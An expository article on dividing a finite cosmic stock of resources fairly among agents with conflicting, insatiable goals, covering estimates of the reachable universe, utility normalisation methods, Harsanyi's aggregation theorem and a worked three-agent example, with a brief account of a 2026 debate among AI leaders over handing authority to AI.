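# Dividing finite resources fairly among agents whose goals conflict and have no limit

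## Finite resources and goals without a limit

Fair division is the study of how to share something limited among parties who want different things from it. Economists, philosophers and mathematicians have mostly studied modest cases, such as dividing an estate, a budget or a divorcing couple's property. Work on advanced AI has raised a harder version, in which one decision-maker controls a fixed stock of matter and energy that several agents (people, organisations, AI systems or anything else with goals) could use. Their goals conflict, and some of the agents would never have enough, so no stock, however large, could satisfy them all. The decision-maker needs a rule for dividing the stock based on the agents' goals.

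### Who would apply the rule

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly over whether an AI system should ever hold such a position. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and think that in many cases it should. Mills also cited a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which described one possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". Amodei wrote that the distribution could be "derived from human values". Mills quoted Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, as opposing the general idea: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive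 of OpenAI, had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei answered the same day. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek report, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will to AI, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He said he opposes AI governing society but often favours AI carrying out a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also complained that his rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", in a passage quoted by Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Axios stood by its report. The executives' stated positions are closer than the tone suggests. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible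 idea", which Castro noted is much like what Amodei says he believes.

Keeping the decision in human hands would not settle which division is fair. A parliament, or states negotiating a treaty over resources in space, would still have to decide how much each party gets. So would an AI system instructed to follow human values, because billions of people want incompatible things and the instruction does not specify how to combine their values. The choice of who decides affects legitimacy and the potential for abuse of power, but the same tests of fairness apply whether a government or a machine chooses the division.

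### How large the stock is

The part of the universe that anyone starting from Earth could ever use is almost certainly finite. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too fast for even a light signal sent today to reach them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region inside that boundary the affectable universe. Its radius is 16.5 billion light years, and Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Less than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe lie within it. *A Map of the Universe* gives a separate count within the same range, finding that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars.

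These figures are upper limits, because spacecraft travel slower than light. The volume they can reach is proportional to the cube of their speed, so spacecraft travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter reachable at light speed. About 98 per cent of the matter is dark matter or very thin gas between galaxies, and Ord doubts that anyone could use either.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give a lower estimate of 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars, assuming self-replicating spacecraft and no other civilisations. They take the figure from *Eternity in six hours* by Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), who calculated that probes could reach 116 million galaxies if launched at half the speed of light and 4.13 billion if launched at 99 per cent of it. That 36-fold difference accounts for much of the spread in the estimate.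 Ord's figures are higher than 10^20 stars partly because he counts about five times as many galaxies. The rest of the gap seems to come from how many stars each estimate assigns to an average galaxy.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that 10^20 stars could support something like 10^35 human lives, or 10^58 or more if the minds run on computers. *How big is the cosmic endowment* (2014), an extract from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, assumes that one star in ten has a planet that people could live on, with a billion inhabitants at a time for a billion years, each living a century. That gives 10^16 lives per habitable planet, an average of 10^15 per star, and 10^35 in total. The figure for digital minds is much more speculative and starts instead from the computing power that a civilisation could draw from each star's light. The two results differ by a factor of 10^23 for the same number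 of stars, so how much good a resource does depends enormously on how it is used.

The assumption that usable resources are finite is well supported but not quite certain. It rests on cosmology that could change. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an astrophysics reference article, explains that a boundary of this kind exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating. If the acceleration died away, there would be no limit on the number of reachable galaxies. Ord suspects that usable resources would be finite even then, because most matter may decay before anyone arrives to collect it, and because an expanding civilisation would eventually run into others. But he leaves open the exotic possibility that a civilisation could perform an infinite amount of computation with a finite amount of energy.

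### Why so much might still be too little

If 10^20 stars were split equally among eight billion people, each person would get about 12 billion stars. Nobody would go short of food, housing or medicine. Any scarcity at this scale would have to come from goals that can use any amount of resources.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that such goals are common among possible AI systems, since matter and energy help with almost any aim. An agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use distant matter to build computers that plan for the planet and defences that protect it. Each addition might help only slightly, but it would take few resources to obtain. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that six hours of the sun's output would power the launch of probes to every galaxy within their range. Bostrom's most extreme case is an agent whose whole goal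 is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification, then to check again. The benefit of each new check shrinks steeply but never quite reaches zero.

That argument assumes that the agent has nothing better to do and that acquiring more has no relevant downside for it. Bostrom also concedes that other powerful agents complicate the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands. An agent with a trivial use for a galaxy might give it up for very little, but other agents, possibly including some humans, would not. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) points out that a future could be wonderful by present standards and still fall radically short of what is possible. Someone who shares that outlook has a serious use for every star if they also think that more flourishing lives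 are always better.

### Measuring how well a share serves a goal

An allocation specifies how much of the resource each agent gets, or what each part of it is used for. Comparing allocations requires knowing how well each one serves the agents. An agent's utility function assigns each outcome a number, which is higher the better the outcome serves that agent's goals.

The usual way to obtain the numbers comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s derived them from choices among gambles. Two outcomes, such as receiving nothing and receiving 100 units of the resource, are given utilities of 0 and 1. The utility of any outcome in between is then a probability. For 30 units, it is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between 30 units for certain and a gamble that gives 100 units with probability p and nothing otherwise. Von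 Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if the agent's preferences over gambles meet a few consistency conditions (for example, it never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A), then it always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

The labels 0 and 1 were arbitrary. Replacing them with 20 and 70 would rescale and shift every number in between, but the agent would make the same choices. If u describes an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Temperature scales are similar, since Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero and in the size of a degree. Relabelling preserves comparisons of differences within one agent, such as the first 50 units being worth three times as much to it as the next 50. The procedure does not compare one agent's numbers with another's.

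### Two meanings of "unbounded"

Writers often call a goal unbounded without saying which of two things they mean. A goal is insatiable if more resources always serve it better, even if the gains shrink, and satiable if a limited amount satisfies it completely. Its utility is unbounded if it has no upper limit, so that for any outcome, we can conceive of one that is better by any given margin. Four functions of the amount x that an agent receives show how insatiability and unbounded utility differ. The logarithm is natural, and the last column gives the guaranteed amount that the agent values as much as a coin toss between 100 units and nothing.

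| Utility | At 1 unit | At 100 units | Gain from the 100th unit | Upper limit | Worth of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, reached at one unit | 0.5 units |
| x/(1+x) | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 1, never reached | 0.98 units |
| log(1+x) | 0.69 | 4.62 | 0.01 | none | 9.05 units |
| x | 1 | 100 | 1 | none | 50 units |

The function min(x, 1), the smaller of x and 1, describes a satiable goal. The other three functions describe insatiable goals, although x/(1+x) is bounded. Bostrom's paperclip maker is of this bounded type if its utility is the probability that it has succeeded, which can keep rising towards 1 but cannot exceed it. The function log(1+x) is unbounded, but its gains shrink, because each further point of utility requires multiplying 1+x by about 2.7. Only the function x is linear in resources, so each further unit adds as much utility as the one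 before.

The height of a utility function's ceiling is arbitrary because the scale is, but whether it has a ceiling is not arbitrary and affects the agent's choices. Suppose each agent can choose between one unit for certain and a small chance of a vast number of units. For the agent with utility x/(1+x), one unit gives half its maximum utility, so it turns down any gamble whose chance of winning is one half or less, however large the prize. The agent with utility log(1+x) will accept a one per cent chance, but only if the prize exceeds 10^30 units. The linear agent will accept the same chance for any prize over 100 units.

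This willingness to pursue ever larger prizes leads to paradoxes when gambles can have payoffs of any size. When dividing a known, finite stock, the absence of a ceiling on utility matters much less than how quickly the gains shrink. If one unit is a star, the logarithmic agent's utility from owning all 10^20 stars is about 46. An agent with utility x/(1+x) gets 91 per cent of the upper limit of its utility from its first ten units, which is why some proposals reserve small shares for goals that need few resources to satisfy. The linear agent's gains never shrink, so two linear agents who want the same stars are in conflict over every one.

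### Ana, Ben and Cal

Most of the difficulty appears in a small example with 100 units to divide among three agents. Unless a case specifies otherwise, each agent cares only about x, the number of units it receives. Ana's utility is min(x, 1), so one unit satisfies her completely. Ben's utility is x, and Cal's is 10x.

Ben's function, x, and Cal's, 10x, differ only in scale. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure they describe the same preferences, so an observer could not tell Ben and Cal apart by their choices among gambles. The ten might still record a fact, for instance that Cal turns each unit into ten times as much of something valuable as Ben does.

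An allocation is Pareto efficient when no other makes someone better off and nobody worse off, a test that needs no comparison between the three. Bostrom and colleagues mean failures of this kind when they list wasted resources and missed gains from cooperation. An equal split of 33⅓ units each fails the test, because 32⅓ of Ana's units do nothing for her and would help Ben or Cal. The efficient allocations are those that use all 100 units and give Ana no more than one. There are infinitely many, including one that gives Ana one unit and Ben and Cal 49.5 each, and one that gives Cal everything.

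What would be a fair division of the 100 units among Ana, Ben and Cal? Satisfying Ana takes one unit, which leaves 99 for Ben and Cal. Ben can object that he wants the remaining units just as Cal does, and Cal can reply that each unit would do ten times as much good for Cal as for Ben, if that comparison is meaningful.

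## Comparing one agent's gain with another's

Cal's reply works only if the 10 in 10x is a fact about Cal rather than a choice of scale. If the decision-maker maximizes the sum of the three utilities, each unit of the resource adds 10 when Cal receives it and at most 1 when Ana or Ben does, so Cal gets all 100 units, even the one that would satisfy Ana. But 100x describes Ben's choices just as well as x does, and with that function Ben gets all 100. The decision-maker cannot tell from the agents' choices which total is right.

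A rule is scale-invariant if multiplying one agent's utility function by a positive number never changes the allocation it selects. An arbitrary choice of units then can't affect the allocation, but neither can a real difference in scale. Cal's utility function is ten times Ben's, so a scale-invariant rule that treats agents with identical functions alike must also treat Ben and Cal alike, even if Cal really does get ten times as much out of each unit. Some rules, such as John Nash's bargaining rule, are scale-invariant without adjustment. A rule that sums utilities is scale-invariant only if the decision-maker first normalises the utility functions, setting each agent's scale from that agent's own preferences.

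### Three views of the comparison

Doubts about adding up different people's happiness are old. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, as saying "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that such comparisons express value judgements and have no place in economic science. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, which defends comparisons on common-sense grounds, most economists follow Robbins in treating every mind as closed to every other. Robbins himself may have been more moderate. Mises Wire, an outlet of the Austrian school of economics, which rejects comparisons, concedes that he never called them meaningless. In a 1938 comment, reprinted in Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Robbins called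 the practical implications of the dispute "very slender".

The economist John Harsanyi, writing in the 1950s, thought that people compare gains all the time by empathy. An observer imagines being Ben, with Ben's tastes and circumstances, then imagines being Cal, and asks which of them the next unit would help more. Harsanyi trusted these judgements because he thought human minds follow broadly the same psychological laws. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) quotes his conclusion that a rational person judging social welfare must "act as if he made quantitative interpersonal comparisons of utility". It adds that his aggregation theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets, so a planner could discount someone for bad taste or give extra weight to a minority. Empathy is a weaker guide when the claimants include companies or AI systems, which may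 work nothing like the observer's own mind.

The third view treats the common scale as a convention chosen for fairness. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord set out three ways to interpret a normalisation. It could be a claim about how strongly people really want things, a way to deliberately override real differences so that someone with enormously strong preferences does not dominate, or a way to supply a scale where no fact exists. Cal can fairly complain if the normalisation overrides real differences, since that discards something true, but loses nothing if there was no fact to discard.

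### Range normalisation

The best-known convention gives each agent's worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If u(a) is an agent's utility from allocation a, the normalised utility is

v(a) = (u(a) − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u).

Relative utilitarianism selects the allocation with the largest sum of these numbers. In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens derived the rule by weakening the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for social choice, mainly to let the intensity of preferences count. Agents have equal say in that moving any of them from their worst outcome to their best counts the same. Börgers and Choo express this in terms of gambles. The planner is willing to shift one percentage point of probability from Ben's best outcome to his worst in return for the opposite shift for Cal.

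With 100 units to divide, Ana's utility already runs from 0 to 1. Ben's becomes x/100, and so does Cal's, because 10x runs from 0 to 1,000. Ana's first unit is worth 1, while each unit is worth 0.01 to Ben or Cal, so Ana gets one unit. The other 99 add 0.99 however Ben and Cal share them, for a total of 1.99, so giving Ben all 99 satisfies the rule as well as splitting them evenly does.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a paper on cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, notes that maximising a sum can yield a range of efficient allocations, and argues for bargaining rules that select a specific allocation directly. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, is less concerned about this. He takes fairness to mean giving everyone equal consideration, which need not produce equal results, and cites the American Arbitration Association's figure that its arbitrators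 find clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases. He would still let a decision-maker split the 99 units evenly, but only to break a tie.

An option that nobody would choose can break this tie. Suppose it is also feasible to leave the units unused and make Ben suffer, which has a utility of −100 for Ben and 0 for the others. All three would prefer an equal split. But including this outcome doubles Ben's range to 200, so each unit he receives counts for only 0.005, and Cal now gets all 99. Ben loses out because something terrible could happen to him. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow had noticed by 1951 that options nobody wants can change the result in this way.

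### Which outcomes set the range

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024), Peitler and Schlag distinguish two versions of the rule. One takes each agent's best and worst outcomes from the feasible options, and the other takes them from everything possible in the setting, whether or not it is feasible now. They illustrate the difference with a case from the economist David Pearce. Four children would each have 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under option y. A fifth child dies under x and lives under y. If only x and y count, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other 0, so x wins by four to one. With two options, range normalisation over the feasible set is the same as majority voting. If the range also includes outcomes where each of the other children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing to their scores and y wins.

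Peitler and Schlag recommend the feasible set for bargaining, where parties divide what they can actually achieve, and the wider set for public policy. The wider set can't be used for Ben and Cal. A larger stock is always conceivable, so a goal that is linear in resources has no best possible outcome to assign the value 1. When Peitler and Schlag extend their results to infinitely many outcomes, they have to exclude agents who lack a best or worst outcome.

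A finite stock solves that problem by making the scale depend on the size of the stock. If there are S units, each is worth 1/S to Ben, which is 0.01 for 100 units and 10^-20 for 10^20 stars. One star is worth 100,000 times less on Ben's scale at the highest estimate of reachable stars (10^23) than at the lowest (10^18), though Ben's goal is the same. Ana's first star is worth 1 in every case.

The effect on allocations depends on the other agent's goal. The table shows how much a rival receives under range normalisation when sharing the stock only with Ben, for the utility functions introduced earlier.

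| Rival's utility | Rival's share of 100 units | Rival's share of 10^20 stars |
|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) | 1 per cent | 1 star |
| x/(1+x) | 9 per cent | about 10 billion stars, or 10^-8 per cent |
| log(1+x) | 21 per cent | 2.2 per cent |
| x | any share (a tie) | any share (a tie) |

So although each star counts for less on Ben's scale as the stock grows, Ben's share rises against any rival who gains less from each extra star. How much the rival's share falls depends on its utility function. Between 10^18 and 10^23 stars, the logarithmic agent's share falls only from 2.4 to 1.9 per cent, but the share of the agent with utility x/(1+x) falls more than 300-fold. A decision-maker who divides the stock before measuring it properly could get the second agent's share badly wrong.

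### Variance and other scales

The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that setting the worst alternative at 0 and the sum of utilities from all alternatives at 1 would be as fair as scaling by range. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, reports that researchers on computer-aided allocation usually make a related assumption, that each agent's utilities for the separate items add up to one. Under this assumption, each of the 100 units has a value of 0.01 for Ana, because any one of them would satisfy her. Each unit is worth the same to Ben and Cal, so the rule no longer favors giving her a unit over giving her nothing.

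MacAskill and his co-authors favour equalising variance, a measure of how widely an agent's utilities spread around their average. They rescale the agent's utility for each option, u(a), to v(a) = (u(a) − m) / s, where m is the agent's mean utility over the options and s is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Calculating m and s requires a probability for each option, and they propose the probabilities the decision-maker would assign before seeing any evidence.

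If every way of dividing the 100 units among the three is equally likely, Ben's and Cal's shares each have a standard deviation of 23.6 units, so each unit is worth 0.042 to either of them. Ana is satisfied in 98 per cent of the divisions, so her utility hardly varies. Its standard deviation is only 0.081, which makes her first unit worth 12.4.

| What the scale equalises | Ana's first unit | Each unit to Ben or Cal | Selected allocation |
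|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 0.01 | 1 to Ana, any split of 99 |
| Sum over separate units | 0.01 | 0.01 | any that wastes nothing |
| Variance | 12.4 | 0.042 | 1 to Ana, any split of 99 |

The case against range normalisation comes mostly from work on moral uncertainty, where the same mathematics is applied to competing moral theories instead of people. In one example, someone must decide whether to lie to a murderer to save their family. They are 99 per cent confident in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation gives both scales the same length, so the one lie counts as much as the whole utilitarian scale. Saving a family covers only a tiny part of that scale, so the theory that forbids lying outweighs the utilitarian one. An agent that rated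 every allocation as simply acceptable or unacceptable would have the same outsized influence over a division of resources.

They also give a geometric argument. With n options, a utility function is a point in n-dimensional space, and a completely indifferent agent lies on the line where all the coordinates are equal. An agent's say is its distance from that line. Ordinary distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving agents equal say means equalizing their variance. But if distance means the largest gap in any one coordinate, the same argument supports equalizing their range. They tentatively prefer variance because a second argument, based on how much a little extra voting weight would benefit each party by its own standards, also supports it.

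Others are not convinced. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with them, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the project failed in a certain sense, since it found no clearly best normalisation. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite series according to every theory under consideration.

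### Counting outcomes

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, build a common scale for two agents without using gambles. An outcome's utility for an agent is the probability that a randomly drawn outcome is one the agent likes no better. Both agents use the same probabilities, so a utility of 0.9 means for either agent that 90 per cent of the possible outcomes are no better. Equal say here means that being at least as good as the same share of outcomes counts equally for both agents. The rule then makes the lower of the two utilities as high as possible.

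Suppose Ana has her unit and every split of the remaining 99 between Ben and Cal is equally likely. If Ben gets x units, his utility is x/99 and Cal's is (99 − x)/99, so the compromise is 49.5 units each. The compromise would be the same if each extra unit were worth much less to Ben than the one before, because only the order in which each agent ranks the outcomes matters.

The multimatum is a negotiation that leads to this result. Ben proposes a set of splits. Cal either picks one or replies with another set at least as large, from which Ben must choose. If Ben offers only splits that give him 80 units or more, Cal can reply with the splits that give Ben 19 or less, and Ben ends up with 19. His best opening is to propose every split that gives him at least 49.5.

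The method does not fit Ana because it assumes that agents are rarely indifferent between outcomes, and she is indifferent among all those that give her one unit or more. In the three-way division, her utility would approach 0.02 as her share neared one unit, then jump to 1. A deeper difficulty is how to choose the probabilities, since the compromise depends on them. When two agents rank outcomes along a line in opposite orders, the compromise is the median outcome, so probabilities that put half their weight on splits giving Ben less than 10 units would give him 10. Echenique and Núñez prove that a suitable choice of probabilities can select any efficient outcome in which neither agent is fully satisfied, and they say that they have not solved the ethical problem of comparing agents' gains.

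### Thermostats and strong desires

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, object that equal-say methods may give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. The objection is strongest when the simple system's goal has no limit. A thermostat that keeps one room warm needs only one unit, but a controller built to warm as many rooms as possible has utility linear in resources, and range normalisation would give it as strong a claim as Ben or Cal to each of the 99 units.

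Defenders of normalisation can reply that it sets how much each claimant counts, and that the decision-maker must first decide who is a claimant, perhaps by asking which systems can have experiences. That test excludes the thermostat, but it gives minds of intermediate complexity either full weight or none. Giving them partial weights would require the kind of comparison that normalisation was supposed to avoid.

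Shulman and Bostrom also object that these methods give powerful agents with good alternatives no more weight than agents with neither power nor good alternatives, so the powerful may refuse to cooperate. Basing the weights on hypothetical bargaining would address this objection. However, they warn that this approach comes dangerously close to "might makes right" and offers no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable whatever their bargaining power.

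Shulman and Bostrom's remaining objection is that equal-say methods ignore the felt strength of a desire, which people use in judging themselves and others. A mild wish and a desperate one count the same if each is the strongest its holder has. Defenders can answer that this is deliberate. If felt strength earned resources, anyone able to design minds could gain more by building ones with overwhelming desires, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that equal-say methods mostly prevent this. How serious the objection is depends on whether Cal's factor of ten is real. If it is, range normalisation ranks giving Cal the 99 units, for a benefit of 990, equally with giving them to Ben, for a benefit of 99.

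## Maximising the sum of utilities

The utilitarian rule selects the allocation with the largest sum of utilities. The early utilitarians gave little argument for adding utilities instead of multiplying them or looking only at the smallest. Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham told his readers to sum up the good and bad effects of an act on each person but never justified the summing. Harsanyi supplied an argument in 1955, in the form of a theorem.

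### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to possible outcomes. It has three premises:

1. Each agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions.
2. The social ranking, which orders lotteries from worse to better overall, satisfies the same axioms.
3. If every agent finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, then A ranks at least as high as B socially. If some agent also strictly prefers A, then A ranks higher.

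It follows that the social ranking always favours the lottery with the higher expected value of

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the agents' utilities and w₁ to wₙ are positive weights.

To see why, suppose Ben and Cal are the only claimants to the 100 units. Splitting the units evenly gives Ben a utility of 50 and Cal 500. Tossing a coin for the whole stock gives each of them the same expected utility as the split, so both are indifferent between the two. By the third premise, the split and the toss are then equally good socially. By the second, the social value of the toss is halfway between that of giving Ben everything and that of giving Cal everything, so the social value of the split is too. The same reasoning with a 30 per cent chance for Ben gives the social value of allotting him 30 units, and it works for every other division. Social value therefore changes linearly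 between the two extremes, so no division in between can be better than both.

When each additional unit brings a smaller gain, the argument applies to utilities instead of units. The third premise makes social value depend only on the pair of expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages their pairs in the proportions of the mix, and by the second premise it averages their social values in the same proportions. Social value must therefore be a weighted sum of the two expected utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect how lotteries rank.

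Harsanyi's formula does not determine the weights, since multiplying Cal's utility function by ten and dividing his weight by ten gives the same social ranking. Peitler and Schlag have to add further conditions to get from the formula to an equal-weight sum of range-normalised utilities. One is that swapping two agents' preferences must leave the social ranking unchanged.

Efficiency alone leads to a similar formula. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who share a machine that can choose between plans at random. The pairs of expected utilities they can reach then form a convex region, so every efficient plan maximises some weighted sum, although one of the weights may be zero. This result does not require Harsanyi's second premise. But Critch points out that a plan that serves one party and ignores the other is also efficient, so the argument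 does little to narrow down what is fair.

Versions of Harsanyi's result hold under much weaker premises. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) extends it to agents who cannot compare some options or who value one good infinitely more than another. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) still derives weighted sums for agents who consider several utility functions and reserve judgement when these disagree. The third premise need not hold exactly either. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) allows the social ranking to go against a unanimous preference as long as the loss in social utility is never more than ε. The social utility function then stays within ε/2 of a weighted sum at every option. If it runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the error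 is at most 0.05. However, Nascimento keeps the expected-utility premises intact, and most criticism has targeted those.

### Tossing a coin for a kidney

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate the objection with a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the fair thing is to toss a coin. But if the two outcomes are equally good, a ranking that satisfies the expected-utility axioms treats the toss as equal to giving the kidney to the first patient. If the patient who gets it has a utility of 1 and the other has 0, the total is 1 with or without the toss.

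Harsanyi replied that the toss does not make anything more equal, since one patient still ends up with the kidney and the other with nothing (Segal summarises this reply in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*). He also replied that people who act for society should meet, "if anything, higher standards of rationality" than in private life. Sen did not think that a higher standard had to include the independence axiom, the condition at issue here, which requires that if A is at least as good as B, replacing B with A in one branch of a lottery never makes the lottery worse. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), which recounts the exchange, finds Harsanyi's premise too strong because it forbids society to be more cautious about risk than its members are.

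The philosopher John Broome replies by keeping the theorem and redescribing the outcomes, so that losing a fair toss is a different outcome from being passed over without one. If unfair treatment harms the loser, the toss produces a larger total. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but they note that someone still has to say exactly how to redescribe the outcomes and show that it can be done without contradiction. Redescription also risks making the premise trivial, because almost any social ranking looks consistent if the descriptions include enough detail. They prefer a theory in which chances are goods. A 50% chance of a kidney can then be worth more to a patient than half of what the kidney is worth, so even a sum of utilities can favour the toss.

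The objection is more serious for a division of resources than for a kidney, because 100 units can be shared. If each unit adds one to the sum whether Ben or Cal gets it, the sum is 100 if Ben gets everything, if the two toss a coin for everything, and if they take 50 each. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) proposes a planner who picks an agent at random and carries out the policy best for that agent. This gives Ben and Cal equal chances, but one of them still gets nothing when both could have had half.

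### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Sen objected instead that the quantities in Harsanyi's sum may not be amounts of welfare, and John Weymark later made this objection more precise. A more cautious Ben might take 25 units for certain in place of an even chance of 100. The function √x fits this choice, since √25 is half of √100. He may be cautious because each extra unit does him less good than the last, or because he dislikes risk even though every unit does him the same good. His choices among gambles would be the same either way. In the second case his welfare is x, so adding up √x for him and others like him does not add up their welfare. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes Sen's verdict that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such". Weymark added that even the plain sum depends on choosing to represent preferences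 by expected utility. Other numbers would represent the same preferences equally well, and the formula for combining those need not be a sum.

Greaves answers that the whole dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup". Before the 1940s, she argues, nobody had defined words like "welfare" precisely enough to settle which scale was right. In her view, Harsanyi proposed a precise meaning for a vague doctrine and then argued that the doctrine was true, rather than mistaking one known quantity for another.

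Fleurbaey and Mongin reply formally, starting with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare and has no view about risk. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Given some technical conditions, they prove that the welfare numbers must be von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, and that anyone else who accepts the premises must maximise a weighted sum of those numbers. The argument depends mainly on the assumption about lotteries, and someone who thinks that the cautious Ben merely dislikes risk has reason to reject that assumption. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that Broome and Mathias Risse had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but their proposal did not persuade him.

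This objection matters less to someone dividing the 100 units than the intensity of the debate suggests, provided that they accept the three premises. Those premises require a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities whether or not anyone calls the result utilitarian. The objection matters more for the weights, because if the utilities do not measure welfare, they do not support Cal's claim that a unit does ten times as much good when it goes to him.

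### Agents who predict different things

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s that when people disagree about them, Harsanyi's other premises conflict, because a social ranking cannot in general both follow every unanimous preference and maximise expected utility on a single set of beliefs.

Critch worked out what an efficient machine would do instead. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, but no robot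 that maximises a sum with fixed weights would follow it.

In an efficient policy, the robot judges how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs. It also multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that the party assigned to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start out equal and the robot sees red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. A second observation of the same kind would make the ratio 81 to one. Control shifts towards whoever predicts better, and Critch compares the machine to a device for settling bets. MIRI, the AI research institute where Critch worked, hopes that developers who disagree about the risks will find jointly owning such a system more attractive than racing each other.

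When goals are linear, a disagreement about a fact can turn into a bet for the whole stock. Suppose Ben and Cal value each unit of a 100-unit cake equally, and the cake is either red or green. Ben thinks red is 51 per cent likely, while Cal thinks it is 49 per cent likely. If Ben gets everything on red and Cal gets everything on green, each expects 51 units, compared with 50 from an even split. Efficiency therefore requires that one of them end up with nothing, even though their probabilities differ by only two percentage points.

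Honouring such an agreement may be unwise, because both parties expect to gain only because they disagree about the facts. An observer who puts the chance at 50 per cent sees no gain for either. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their own tastes, but that their beliefs about the world deserve less deference. Critch points out that the result takes the starting weights as given and ignores what each party could get by walking away. It also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have nothing left to learn from them. He adds that the parties may have an incentive to misreport what they believe or want.

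### Linear goals and shrinking gains

Maximising the sum of the three utilities, taken at face value, gives Cal everything. The total is 1,000, compared with 991 if Ana gets her one unit, so Ana gets nothing in order for Cal to gain about one per cent.

Changing the weights can help Ana, who gets her unit if her weight is more than ten times Cal's, but it cannot produce a stable compromise between Ben and Cal. Ben gets nothing if his weight is 9.9 times Cal's and everything if it is 10.1 times. At exactly ten, every split between them gives the same weighted sum. A small error in a comparison that nobody knows how to make precisely would redirect the entire stock.

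If each extra unit instead brings a smaller gain than the last, the decision-maker maximises the sum by moving units to whoever gains more from the next one, until the next unit is worth the same to everyone who could still use it. The table keeps Cal's factor of ten and Ana's modest goal, and changes only how fast Ben's and Cal's gains fall.

| Ben's utility (Cal's is ten times as high) | Ana | Ben | Cal |
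|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| √x | 1 | 1.0 | 98.0 |
| log(1+x) | 1 | 8.2 | 90.8 |
| x/(1+x) | 1 | 23.3 | 75.7 |

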